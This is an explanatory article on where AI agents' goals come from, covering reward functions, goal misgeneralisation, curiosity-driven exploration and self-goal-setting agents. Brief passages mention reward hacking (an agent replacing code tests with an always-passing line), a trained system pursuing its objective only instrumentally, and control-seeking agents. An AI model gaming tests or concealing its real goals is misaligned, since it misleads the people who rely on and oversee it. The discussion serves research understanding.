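# Where agent goals come from: curiosity, social learning and design

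## What is an agent's goal, and who specifies it?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions that change them, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a language model that operates a computer. A goal is an outcome that an agent tends to bring about across varied circumstances, whether or not it represents that outcome internally. Engineers usually supply the goal. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) says that they decide in advance what an agent should practise, what it should optimise and what counts as progress. Goals can also form without anyone stating them, as an agent explores, learns from others or undergoes selection.

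Most of the terms used to discuss an agent's goals come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error.

### A grid with nine cells

A robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a three-by-three grid, and a charger stands in the top-right corner. The cell the robot occupies is the *state*. The robot's *actions* are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. A *policy* is an agent's rule for picking an action in each state. "Go up if you can, otherwise go right" is a policy, and so is rolling a four-sided die to choose a direction.

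A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to what happens, which training uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, writes the simplest kind, a reward for reaching a goal state $g$, like this:

$$R_g(s) = 1 \text{ if } s = g, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Eight of the nine cells therefore score zero, and reward alone gives the robot no reason to prefer one of them to another. *Value* fills that gap. The value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect from there onward, with later rewards counting for less:

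$$V_g^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_g(s_0) + \gamma R_g(s_1) + \gamma^2 R_g(s_2) + \dots\right], \quad s_0 = s.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.9 and the run ends at the charger. A policy that takes a shortest path needs four moves, so the starting cell has a value of $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. A policy that takes six moves lowers that to about 0.53. The cell next to the charger has a value of 0.9 if the robot steps straight onto the charger. Many learning methods estimate these values from experience and shift the policy towards actions that lead to higher values. Without being given a route, the robot ends up heading for the charger from anywhere on the floor.

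A state's value can also be lower than its immediate reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, describes a five-by-five grid in which one cell gives a reward of 10 and then moves the agent next to the edge. Bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. For an agent that moves at random, the cell with the reward of 10 has a value of only 8.8.

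### Three things that people call the goal

The robot's goal could mean the signal that trained it, whatever inside it represents the charger and steers it there, or the outcome an onlooker would infer from watching it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives each of these a name. The *base objective* is the criterion a training process uses to select among possible systems. The *mesa-objective* is the criterion the trained system itself uses to choose among its possible outputs, if it runs any such search. The *behavioural objective* is the one that perfect inference from the system's behaviour would recover. A bottle cap has a purpose, since someone designed it to keep water in, but it has no mesa-objective because it doesn't search over possible outputs.

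The meaning of "goal" also varies by discipline. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, note that reinforcement learning usually treats the goal as the objective that the agent optimises, which reward defines. They instead define a goal as a representation of a future state that the agent is motivated to realise, and in their account the current goal determines what counts as rewarding.

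None of this matters much in the nine-cell grid, because the three coincide. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network in which they differ. Other researchers had trained the network to find cheese in mazes, with a reward of +10 for reaching it. The reward did not depend on where the cheese was, but throughout training the cheese was somewhere in the top-right five-by-five region. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went past it towards the top-right corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

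Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese and the route to the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three measures of distance, including how far the cheese lay from the fork, predicted the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy, so the choice was partly systematic. In one layer, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers raised just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in one of those channels, the network often went to the matching spot in the maze instead of the cheese.

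The signal was only about cheese. The network contained machinery for seeking cheese and presumably something else that drew it to the corner. Which goal an onlooker named would have depended on which mazes they watched. Someone who saw only the training mazes could not have told the two goals apart.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, see a deeper problem with identifying goals by observation. If a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, aimless wandering fits the hypothesis that it wants cheese as well as any other behaviour does. If the mouse does run to some cheese, it may want that piece, any piece, or an end to hunger, and each reading needs its own test. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. They seem right that observation can't finally settle what a system's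 goal is, but too pessimistic about what a further test can show. Moving the cheese did rule out the hypothesis that the network simply wanted cheese. Their argument does establish that a claim about a goal is only as good as the range of circumstances in which it has been tested, which is why the definition above includes "across varied circumstances".

Examining a model's internal activity also has limits as a way to identify its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigate grids written as text. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The better probe labelled around 70% of cells correctly. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9% were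 right on the reconstructed one, so many of the failures look like mistakes about the map rather than the lack of a goal. But editing the activity one layer at a time did not change the model's choices; only editing all layers at once had an effect. The probes show that the model's activity contains information about the map, but not that the model acts on that information. The cheese maze provides stronger evidence on that point.

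### What a designer can write

An agent's designer can specify an outcome, a drive, an environment or a selection rule, in any combination. The nine-cell floor example can include all four.

| What the designer writes | On the nine-cell floor | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | One point for standing on the charger | The route |
| The drive | A point for any move that improves the robot's own predictions | Which cells the robot comes to seek |
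| The environment | Walls, a ramp, a second robot, and no points | What the robot does with them, if anything |
| The rule of selection | Run a hundred robots and copy the ten that keep moving longest | Every habit that keeps a robot moving, recharging included |

**The outcome.** Writing an outcome takes two steps, which Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate with a story about a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice first has a task in mind, and then she looks for a reward function that will get Bob to do it. The second step can fail even when the first is perfectly clear. Suppose Bob's world has two states with two actions in each, and Alice will accept any policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. She likes the three acceptable policies equally. For all three to be equally best, either action must do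 equally well in each state, and then the forbidden combination does equally well too. No reward that depends only on the current step, and not on history, expresses what she wants. (She can get close if she lets the acceptable policies differ a little in value.)

More often, the failure happens because the designer misjudges what to reward. In their chapter, Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture pieces but lose the game. Using plain language doesn't remove the gap between the task someone has in mind and how they express it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes today's agents as systems that work with a desired future state, which is often given to them in ordinary words and incompletely specified.

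With a **drive**, the designer writes a signal that depends on the agent's own condition, such as "seek what you learn from". Gershman distinguishes objectives that apply uniformly to any agent from objectives whose definition refers to features of the particular agent. Under a learning drive, a robot gets no more reward from a cell once it knows that cell, so two robots with different histories will head for different cells. Such a signal is usually called intrinsic reward, meaning reward computed from the agent's own learning or abilities rather than from success at an outside task.

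The learning algorithm need not change when the source of the reward does. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the theory assumes a reward signal exists without specifying what generates it. The source may be inside the animal or robot but outside the part that learns. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, sort agents by where their goals come from: the environment, the agent itself, or the agent under the influence of social partners. This classification does not identify what the designer wrote, because even an agent that generates all its own goals runs a goal generator, which someone may have written.

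**The environment.** A designer can also build a world without setting a task in it. *Is this machine playing?* reports on an agent named Eko, whose designers placed it on a simulated island without telling it what to do. Eko built things, climbed, made up games and returned to old activities in new forms, and some agents found uses for the island that its designers had not known about. The underlying model's weights stayed fixed, and what the agents learned accumulated in text files. Eko therefore had whatever tendencies earlier training had left in the model, so its behavior cannot be attributed to the island alone.

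**The rule of selection.** Selection is any process that keeps or copies some behaviours and discards others according to their results. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) simulated an agent on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Their fitness rule gave one point for every time step on which the agent was not hungry and nothing for water, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They let agents learn under each of 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps and compared the agents' fitness.

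Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one penalised thirst. The best one assigned −0.05 to "hungry and thirsty" and −0.01 to "hungry but not thirsty". The size of the penalty also mattered, because some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agents drank far more and ended with lower fitness. Nobody had specified that water was valuable, but the researchers had restricted the search to rewards that depended on hunger and thirst. If they had left out thirst, the search could not have found the penalty.

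### Specified, predictable, desirable

A goal is specified if a designer or user stated its content in advance, and emergent if nobody did and it formed through learning, interaction or selection. If the designer wrote the outcome and the agent pursues it, the goal is specified. If the designer wrote only a drive, a world or a rule of selection, whatever the agent comes to pursue is emergent, however much work went into the set-up. One system can have both kinds of goal, as the maze network did with its specified goal of reaching the cheese and its emergent goal of reaching the corner.

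In Singh and colleagues' simulation, successful agents' goal of seeking water was emergent because nobody wrote it down, even though anyone who knew that thirst blocked eating could have guessed it. The size of the best penalty would have been much harder to guess.

Whether a goal is desirable is also a separate question from whether anyone specified it. *Reward Function Design*, an online primer, gives the example of a reward for code that passes its tests. An agent can collect the full reward by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success, which meets the goal its designers specified but isn't what they wanted. In the thirst simulation, by contrast, a goal that nobody specified made the agents better at the only thing the researchers measured. These two cases show that specified goals and wanted goals can differ, but not how often emergent goals turn out well.

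### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. Molinaro and Collins give the example of someone who wants to become a doctor partly for the salary and the comforts it may buy. Without the salary, that part of the motive should disappear. This suggests that we can generally test whether a goal is instrumental by removing its link to the other goal and seeing whether the agent stops pursuing it.

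Arghal and colleagues ran something close to that test on their language model. In one grid, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The key was therefore mostly an instrumental goal that the model dropped when it no longer served a purpose, though a weak tendency to move towards the key remained.

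Selection can turn a means into an end. Under Singh and colleagues' fitness rule, drinking has value only because it makes eating possible. But the reward function that scores best under this rule penalises thirst directly, so for the agent that learns from it, relief from thirst is valuable in itself. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution as a similar case, but only as an analogy. Evolution selects organisms for passing on their genes, yet people rarely care how common their genes are, and some choose not to have children.

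Hubinger and colleagues describe a possible trained system that models its own training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other goal. As long as pursuing the objective served that goal, the system could behave the same way as one that pursued the objective for its own sake.

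## What does curiosity reward?

A designer who gives an agent a drive instead of an outcome still has to write a formula for it. Researchers have used the word "curiosity" for several formulas, and they can send the same robot to different places. The agent usually learns from a sum of two rewards:

$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta\, r_t^{i}.$$

Here $r_t^{e}$ is the reward for an outside task at time $t$, $r_t^{i}$ is the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ sets how much curiosity counts. According to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025), the intrinsic reward helps because in many tasks the outside reward comes only at the exit of a maze or after a long sequence of actions, so the agent has almost nothing to learn from until then. Some experiments train agents on curiosity alone.

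### Prediction error and the noisy television

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for being wrong. The agent has a world model, a learned predictor that takes the current state and action and guesses what the agent will observe next. The reward is the distance between the guess and what actually happens, which Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write as

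$$r_t^{i} = e(s_t, a_t \mid \theta_t) = \lVert \theta_t(s_t, a_t) - s_{t+1} \rVert,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the world model at time $t$. A large error suggests that there is something to learn. As the model improves, the error shrinks and the agent goes elsewhere.

This works only if the model can improve. Suppose the nine-cell floor has a ramp, a second robot that patrols in a complicated but fixed pattern, and a television that randomly shows black (0) or white (1). Each visit to the ramp halves the first robot's prediction error there, and each visit to the second robot cuts the error there by a tenth. The best prediction for the television is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time.

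| Visit to that object | Error at the ramp | Error at the second robot | Error at the television |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2nd | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 3rd | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 4th | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 5th | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 6th | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 7th | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

If the robot always goes where it expects the largest error, it visits the second robot six times and the ramp once. Its next errors with them would be 0.48 and 0.40, both below the television's 0.50, so it goes to the television and stays there. It learns nothing more, although it has only partly learned about the second robot and the ramp.

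In 1991 Schmidhuber also proposed rewarding the fall in error instead of the error itself. The ramp then yields rewards of 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 on successive return visits, the second robot yields 0.09, 0.08 and so on, and the television yields nothing. After trying each object twice, the robot returns to the ramp until a visit there yields only 0.05, and then turns to the second robot. This reward measures learning progress, the rate at which an agent's predictions or skills are improving. In 2007 Oudeyer and colleagues based a system called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity on learning progress. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) describes the system as dividing what the robot can sense and do into regions and tracking how fast the error is falling in each.

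### Filtering out the noise

Learning progress looks like the better reward, but for a long time it was hard to compute for agents that learn from images. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) wrote that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure it. They used prediction error instead and tried to filter out the noise before computing the reward.

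Their example was an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where each leaf will be, and it has no reason to care. Pathak and colleagues wanted the agent to attend to things it controls and things that can affect it, and to ignore everything else. They trained one network to look at two successive observations and work out which action the agent had taken in between. To do that, the network needs to encode only what the action changed. A second network then predicts the next observation in this encoding, $\phi$, and its error is the reward:

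$$r_t^{i} = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2,$$

where $\eta$ is a scaling factor. With no other reward, their agent got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran agents of this type in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, without giving them any score. Agents with Pathak and colleagues' encoding collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, so an agent that seeks unfamiliar patterns also scores points. The researchers withheld the signal that a game was over, but the agents still learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict.

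Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at laying out a world so that exploring it leads to success. The curious agent's scores would then depend partly on the designers' choices. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the agent could do worse than one acting at random.

The filter also failed to remove noise that the agent caused itself, because it discarded only what the agent didn't influence. Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze, gave the agent control of it, and found that an agent that causes the randomness itself can collect reward without making progress. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes this as handing the agent a remote control. Hou and colleagues later measured the harm in a simulated car task by adding an action that froze the car and replaced its observation with random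 numbers. The share of the task's states that Pathak and colleagues' method reached fell from 91% to 13%.

### Measuring what the agent learns

Recent work has returned to learning progress and found ways to estimate it with neural networks. The obvious estimate compares the model's error on one observation before and after it trains on that observation:

$$r_t^{i} = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}.$$

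Bhaskara and Wang tested it on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell showed the agent a picture of 200 black or white pixels, which stayed the same in one half of the grid and was random on every visit in the other. After 35,000 steps they measured the model's error on the fixed pictures. A model that answered 0.5 for every pixel would have an error of 7.07.

The agent rewarded for prediction error spent nearly all its time among the random pictures and ended at 7.11, where lower is better. The agent rewarded for one-step learning progress ended at 2.94, which was much better but still worse than the 2.35 reached by an agent that wandered at random. A likely reason is that training on a random picture makes the model fit that picture slightly better, which counts as progress even though the next picture is no easier to predict.

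Bhaskara and Wang's remedy is to add a second network, a critic, that learns how much error will remain at each place however long the agent trains. The reward is the current error minus that minimum, so it measures how much is left to learn, not how fast the agent is learning it. On the nine-cell floor, the reward would be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the television and, at first, the full 0.9 for the second robot. In Bhaskara and Wang's experiment, the agent with a critic reached an error of 1.86, close to the 1.74 of an agent given the true minimum. It also spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for the random agent. They ran the experiment in one small grid, chosen to contain the problem, and have not yet tried the method in richer environments.

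Hou and colleagues instead use their second network to predict how large the world model's error was before its latest update. The reward is that predicted old error minus the new error. In the simulated car task, their agent reached 77% of the states without noise and 67% with it, the smallest drop of the seven methods they compared. But without noise, three of the other methods reached about 90% and a fourth reached 82%, so the protection against noise seems to reduce exploration in worlds without it.

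They also relate their reward to *information gain*, which measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs. If $p(\theta)$ is the probability the agent gives to each possible model of the world, and $p(\theta \mid D)$ is the probability after it sees data $D$, then

$$\mathrm{IG} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid D)\,\Vert\,p(\theta)\big) = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid D)\,\log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid D)}{p(\theta)}.$$

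If an agent knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal odds, the first toss gives one bit of information and later tosses give none. If it knows instead that the coin is fair, every toss is a surprise but gives no information. The same is true of a television showing noise, once the agent knows that it is noise. Under certain assumptions about the noise, Hou and colleagues prove that their reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. Computing information gain directly means keeping a probability for every candidate model, which takes a lot of computation for an agent that sees images.

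*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* treats learning progress as an abstract target that nobody has defined exactly, and all these formulas as proxies for it. Robot builders still combine these proxies. *Learning to See through Action* (2026), for instance, computes a robot's curiosity from the errors of its vision model and its world model.

### Novelty and control

Two other families of intrinsic reward don't depend on how well the agent predicts. One rewards *novelty*. The simplest version keeps a count $N(s)$ of visits to each state and pays a bonus that shrinks as the count grows, such as $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$. Another version rewards the agent for spreading its time widely, which the entropy of its visits measures:

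$$H(S) = -\sum_{s} p(s) \log_2 p(s),$$

where $p(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$. A robot that never leaves one cell of the nine-cell floor scores 0 bits, and one that divides its time equally among all nine scores $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2.

Counting fails when states almost never repeat, as with camera images. In random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced later in 2018, the agent instead tries to predict the output of a second network whose random weights never change. It predicts well for observations like those it has seen before, so the error indicates how new an observation is. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) points out that a television flipping between a few preset images would not distract such an agent for long, but one with an endless supply of new images could distract it forever. The method therefore depends heavily on the input the designer chooses.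 In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, random network distillation ended with an error of 2.22 when its input was the agent's position and 6.84 when its input was the picture.

The other family rewards control. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced *empowerment* in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. For a single step from state $s$ it is

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(S'; A \mid s).$$

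The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits that the choice of action $A$ conveys about the next state $S'$, and the formula uses the mix of actions that maximizes it. When each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results. From the centre of the nine-cell floor, the four moves lead to four different cells, which gives $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave the robot where it was, so there are only three different results, which gives about 1.6 bits. A television that shows random pictures whatever the robot does adds nothing to empowerment, because the robot's actions don't affect which pictures appear.

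Empowerment avoids the noise trap by design, but it takes a lot of computation in large worlds. An agent that seeks control may also seek more than people want it to have.

### Adults, children and agents in the same game

*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) examined which of these quantities are associated with good exploration in people. It compared 24 adults, 26 children aged 8 to 12 and several kinds of AI agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Players gather food and materials, make tools and fight off monsters. Some steps depend on others. For example, a player needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine coal. The human players watched a short video about the controller and then played for up to 20 minutes, with no score or stated objective. Children took over 1,300 actions on average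 and adults over 2,700.

The researchers trained one kind of agent on an entropy reward, another on a reward inspired by information gain, and a third on a reward for reaching the game's milestones. Each agent had a million steps. A fourth kind acted at random.

Adults did better than both kinds of curious agent on all five of the study's measures of milestones reached and ground covered. The agents rewarded for information gain did about as well as the children, except that they saw less of the map. The study's 2025 preprint, Lidayan, Du and colleagues' *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, reported that agents needed over 100 times as many interactions to match human performance. Better motivation can't explain the whole difference, since the people had a lifetime of knowledge about things like trees and axes and the agents started with none.

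Milestone scores rose with entropy and empowerment in both adults and children, but rose reliably with information gain only in adults. The researchers suggest that children try as many things as adults do, but that more of their attempts have no effect. The link with information gain in adults is the least secure of these results, because the researchers had not found it when they wrote the preprint.

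The correlations don't establish that any player was seeking novelty or control. In this study, a player's state included their inventory, and total empowerment was summed over states, with anything untried counting for little. A player who made a pickaxe for any reason would enter new states and find new things to do there, which would tend to raise both measures.

Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment climbed steadily throughout. Lidayan and colleagues infer that novelty may be the better guide early on, when there is still much to see, and control may be better later. They propose combining the two in artificial agents but have not tested this. They trained no agent on empowerment because it would have taken too much computation, yet their agents showed the same pattern over time. The pattern may therefore come from the structure of the game as much as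 from what the players wanted.

A reward can measure something far from what its designers intended. In a study by Lidayan and colleagues, agents trained to maximise entropy ended with less of it than the other trained agents. The researchers measured entropy over a compact description of what the player faced and carried, but the agents estimated it from far more detailed input, much of which varied in ways that didn't matter. The researchers compare this to the noisy television.

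### Exploring without a lasting goal

A reward for learning fades as the agent learns. When Hou and colleagues' agent played Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare, its intrinsic reward faded as it ran out of new things to learn, then jumped when it reached a new area after about 20 million steps. The robot on the nine-cell floor likewise seeks the ramp for a few visits and then stops. Improvement in its own predictions is the only thing it brings about in all circumstances, and its designer wrote that drive.

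Gershman considers this loss of interest useful because an agent that only maximises reward would stay at the end of a maze, or keep retracing the winning path, for as long as the reward continued. An agent drawn to better-than-expected results moves on once it knows the way, so it explores more. But an agent that always moves on will not finish or maintain anything once it has stopped learning from it.

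Empowerment doesn't fade in the same way, because a corner offers fewer options than the centre however well the robot knows the floor. The robot therefore keeps preferring places where it could do many things, but empowerment gives it no reason to do any particular one of them.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, distinguishes investigating a given subject from choosing what to investigate. An agent can investigate a given subject by predicting its environment, updating those predictions from what it observes, picking actions that should improve them and retaining what it learns. The paper argues that current language-model agents fall short even of this. Choosing the subject is a further requirement, which a formula for learning progress meets only in the limited sense that it ranks what the agent has already come across.

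Some of the children who played Crafter talked to themselves during the game, often naming a goal, such as "I need to mine some stuff". Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, the share of remarks that stated a goal correlated at 0.80 with the average number of milestones they reached per game. The share that asked a question did not correlate significantly with any score. Ten children is a very small sample, and Lidayan and colleagues caution that keener explorers may have been more likely to say their goals aloud. Still, a child who says "I wanna get the tree" has chosen an outcome and can keep working towards it after the tree is no longer new.

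## How can an agent set its own goals?

Unlike a curious agent, a child who decides to get the tree has an outcome to aim for and a way to tell whether it has happened. Researchers call an agent *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end", if it generates its own goals and judges for itself whether it has reached them. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) contrasts intrinsic rewards for knowledge, such as prediction error and information gain, with intrinsic rewards for competence, which an agent earns by achieving goals it has set.

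### The loop

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, $g = (z_g, R_g)$. The first part, $z_g$, is a compact description of the goal, and the second, $R_g$, is a function that measures progress towards it. On the nine-cell floor, $z_g$ could be the coordinates of a cell, and $R_g$ the one-point reward for standing there. The robot's policy takes the goal's description as an input alongside the current state, so a single policy can learn to reach all nine cells. An autotelic robot then repeats these steps:

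1. It observes where it is.
2. It samples a goal from the set of goals it can represent, say the centre cell.
3. It acts, choosing each move in light of both its position and the goal.
4. It applies $R_g$ to what happened and so computes its own reward.
5. It uses that reward to improve its policy.
6. It may also revise how it describes goals, how it measures success and how often it samples each goal.

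The robot can also learn from failed attempts. If it aims for the top-right corner and ends up in the centre, it can relabel the run as a successful attempt to reach the centre. Colas and colleagues say that this method, known as hindsight learning, greatly reduces the experience an agent needs.

An agent can set its own goals with very little freedom. Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic as long as it selects its goals, even if its designers wrote the goal descriptions, limited the set of possible goals and defined the tests for success. They discuss Agent57, a system that chooses at the start of each training episode how to weigh outside reward against curiosity. Its creators did not describe this as choosing a goal, but Colas and colleagues argue that Agent57 is autotelic if the choosing mechanism counts as part of the agent. On that definition, moving a random number generator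 from the training program into the agent can be enough to make it autotelic, so it is more informative to ask where the set of possible goals came from than whether the agent selects among them.

### Where the possible goals come from

Usually a designer writes the set of goals the agent can choose from. In a maze, the set might be every position. For a robot arm, it might be every place on the table where a block could lie, with the distance to the target as the measure of success. Some hand-written sets are very large, but the agent still can't choose a goal outside them. One system that Colas and colleagues describe combines relations such as "near", "on" and "holding" with objects and players to make an enormous number of goals.

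An agent can build its set of goals from its own experience instead of having a designer list them. The simplest method is to store the outcomes it has reached and aim for them again. An agent with a camera can train a network to generate images like those it has seen, then use each new image as a goal. An agent can also learn its own measure of success, for example by estimating how many steps separate any two states. Two such agents with different histories will have different goals.

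But an agent that learns its goals from past outcomes can only set goals within the *convex hull* of those outcomes, the region they enclose. Suppose a robot has seen a block in three places on a table. It can aim for any point in the triangle between them but not the far edge of the table. The region grows if a clumsy push sends the block outside the triangle, but the robot can't aim for such a place beforehand. Colas and colleagues say this drastically limits the discovery of new behaviours.

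Language lets an agent set new goals by recombining parts of sentences it already understands. An agent that has learned what "push the red block" and "lift the blue ball" mean can set itself the goal "lift the red block" without having seen it happen. An algorithm called IMAGINE does this, and Colas and colleagues report that it improved both exploration and performance on unfamiliar goals. Some of the new sentences will describe things that can't happen, so the agent also has to find out which goals are worth keeping. Teodorescu and Yuan (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, expect goal selection to lead an agent from easy goals to harder ones until it has mastered every skill it can. They therefore consider how the agent represents goals to be of the greatest importance.

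Recombination can produce only so many goals. Twenty verbs and twenty nouns make 400 two-word goals, and an observer who knows the words will eventually have seen them all. Sigaud and colleagues define an open-ended process as one that, from time to time and without end, produces things an observer considers new. By that standard, an agent with a fixed vocabulary and a limit on sentence length is not open-ended, even if it takes a very long time to run out of goals.

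### An agent that experiments on artificial life

In *The Artificial Experimentalist*, Cvjetko, Hartl and colleagues (2026) built CARL, an autotelic agent that acts on Lenia, a cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change by the same local rule. In Lenia, each cell holds a value between 0 and 1, which rises or falls depending on a weighted sum of the values around it. Some versions of the rule support *solitons*, compact patterns that hold together and often glide across the grid. At each step, CARL can add or remove mass in a small disc, or do nothing.

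At the start of each episode, CARL draws a goal with three parts: a target $\tau$ for the total mass on the grid, a price $c$ for each intervention, and one of 85 versions of Lenia's rule. The target lies between 0 and 200 and the price between 0 and 0.2, and every combination is equally likely. The reward at each step is

$$r = -\sqrt{\frac{|M - \tau|}{N}} - c \cdot [\text{CARL intervened}],$$

where $M$ is the current mass, $N$ is the number of cells (64 × 64, or 4,096) and the bracket equals 1 if CARL intervened and 0 if it did not. Suppose the target is 125 and the mass is 100. The error costs $\sqrt{25/4096}$, or about 0.08 per step. At a price of 0.1, a single intervention costs more than that, so constant correction is a bad bargain. A pattern that keeps its own mass steady is much cheaper.

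CARL learned to make solitons even though it wasn't explicitly rewarded for making them. Cvjetko and colleagues let the final grid from each run evolve for another 5,000 steps without CARL, and counted a soliton if some mass remained but filled less than 10% of the grid's capacity. CARL succeeded most often with target masses between 100 and 150. For high targets, it made several solitons whose masses added up to the right total. CARL produced solitons more often, and under more versions of the rule, than simple programs that added or removed mass to approach the same target but could not learn where to put it.

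CARL makes solitons across many rules and starting grids, so this is an emergent goal. It is hardly surprising, because Cvjetko and colleagues designed the penalty on interventions to favour self-sustaining patterns and chose the 85 rules because they support solitons. Soliton-making also looks instrumental, a way to hold the mass steady with little intervention, yet CARL made solitons almost as often when the penalty was small or zero. Either CARL kept making solitons after it no longer had that reason to, or a soliton is the easiest way to hold the mass steady whatever the penalty.

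The researchers then trained a second agent to steer 48 of the solitons that the first had found, in a direction it drew at random for each episode. On a scale where 1 means perfect alignment, the solitons' movement scored 0.91 for the directions and solitons used in training, and 0.76 when both were new. The policy works the same way whether the agent or a person supplies the goal, so a person could also choose the direction and guide a soliton through a maze, although the agent had never trained with a goal that changed partway through an episode.

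CARL learns how to achieve its goals, but its designers set the goals, the test for success and the probability of choosing each goal. Cvjetko and colleagues acknowledge that the mass target reflects a designer's intuition about Lenia. They suggest that intrinsic rewards or a sampling rule that adapts to experience could reduce this dependence on the designer.

### Choosing what to practise

An agent that chooses goals uniformly wastes practice on trivial or impossible ones. Some agents therefore favour goals they reach about half the time. This works badly when success depends on luck, as in the nine-cell floor example. Suppose the robot has practised five goals and compares its earlier success rate on each with its recent one.

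| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Change | (1 − recent success) × size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the charger | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Climb the ramp | 30% | 50% | +0.20 | 0.10 |
| Turn the television white | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Pass through the wall | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Catch the second robot | 80% | 60% | −0.20 | 0.08 |

A robot that preferred goals of middling difficulty would be as likely to choose the television as the ramp. Choosing goals by learning progress in skills, rather than in predictions, avoids this. The last column follows a formula that Colas and colleagues describe. It favours goals where performance is changing and success is still low. Because it uses the size of the change and ignores its direction, the robot also returns to a skill it is losing.

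### Expected prediction error

Gershman asks what quantity an agent should maximise when it chooses among goals. At the lower level of his framework, the agent learns to reach its current goal. At the upper level, each action is the choice of a goal, and the state includes facts about the agent, such as what it currently expects. Gershman calls the quantity the agent maximises at the upper level a *subjective function*, because its value depends on the agent's own condition.

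His candidate is *expected prediction error*. While pursuing goal $g$, the agent keeps an estimate $\hat{V}_g(s)$ of each state's value. At every step it can compare that estimate with the reward it receives plus the discounted estimate for the next state:

$$\delta_t = R_g(s_t) + \gamma \hat{V}_g(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}_g(s_t).$$

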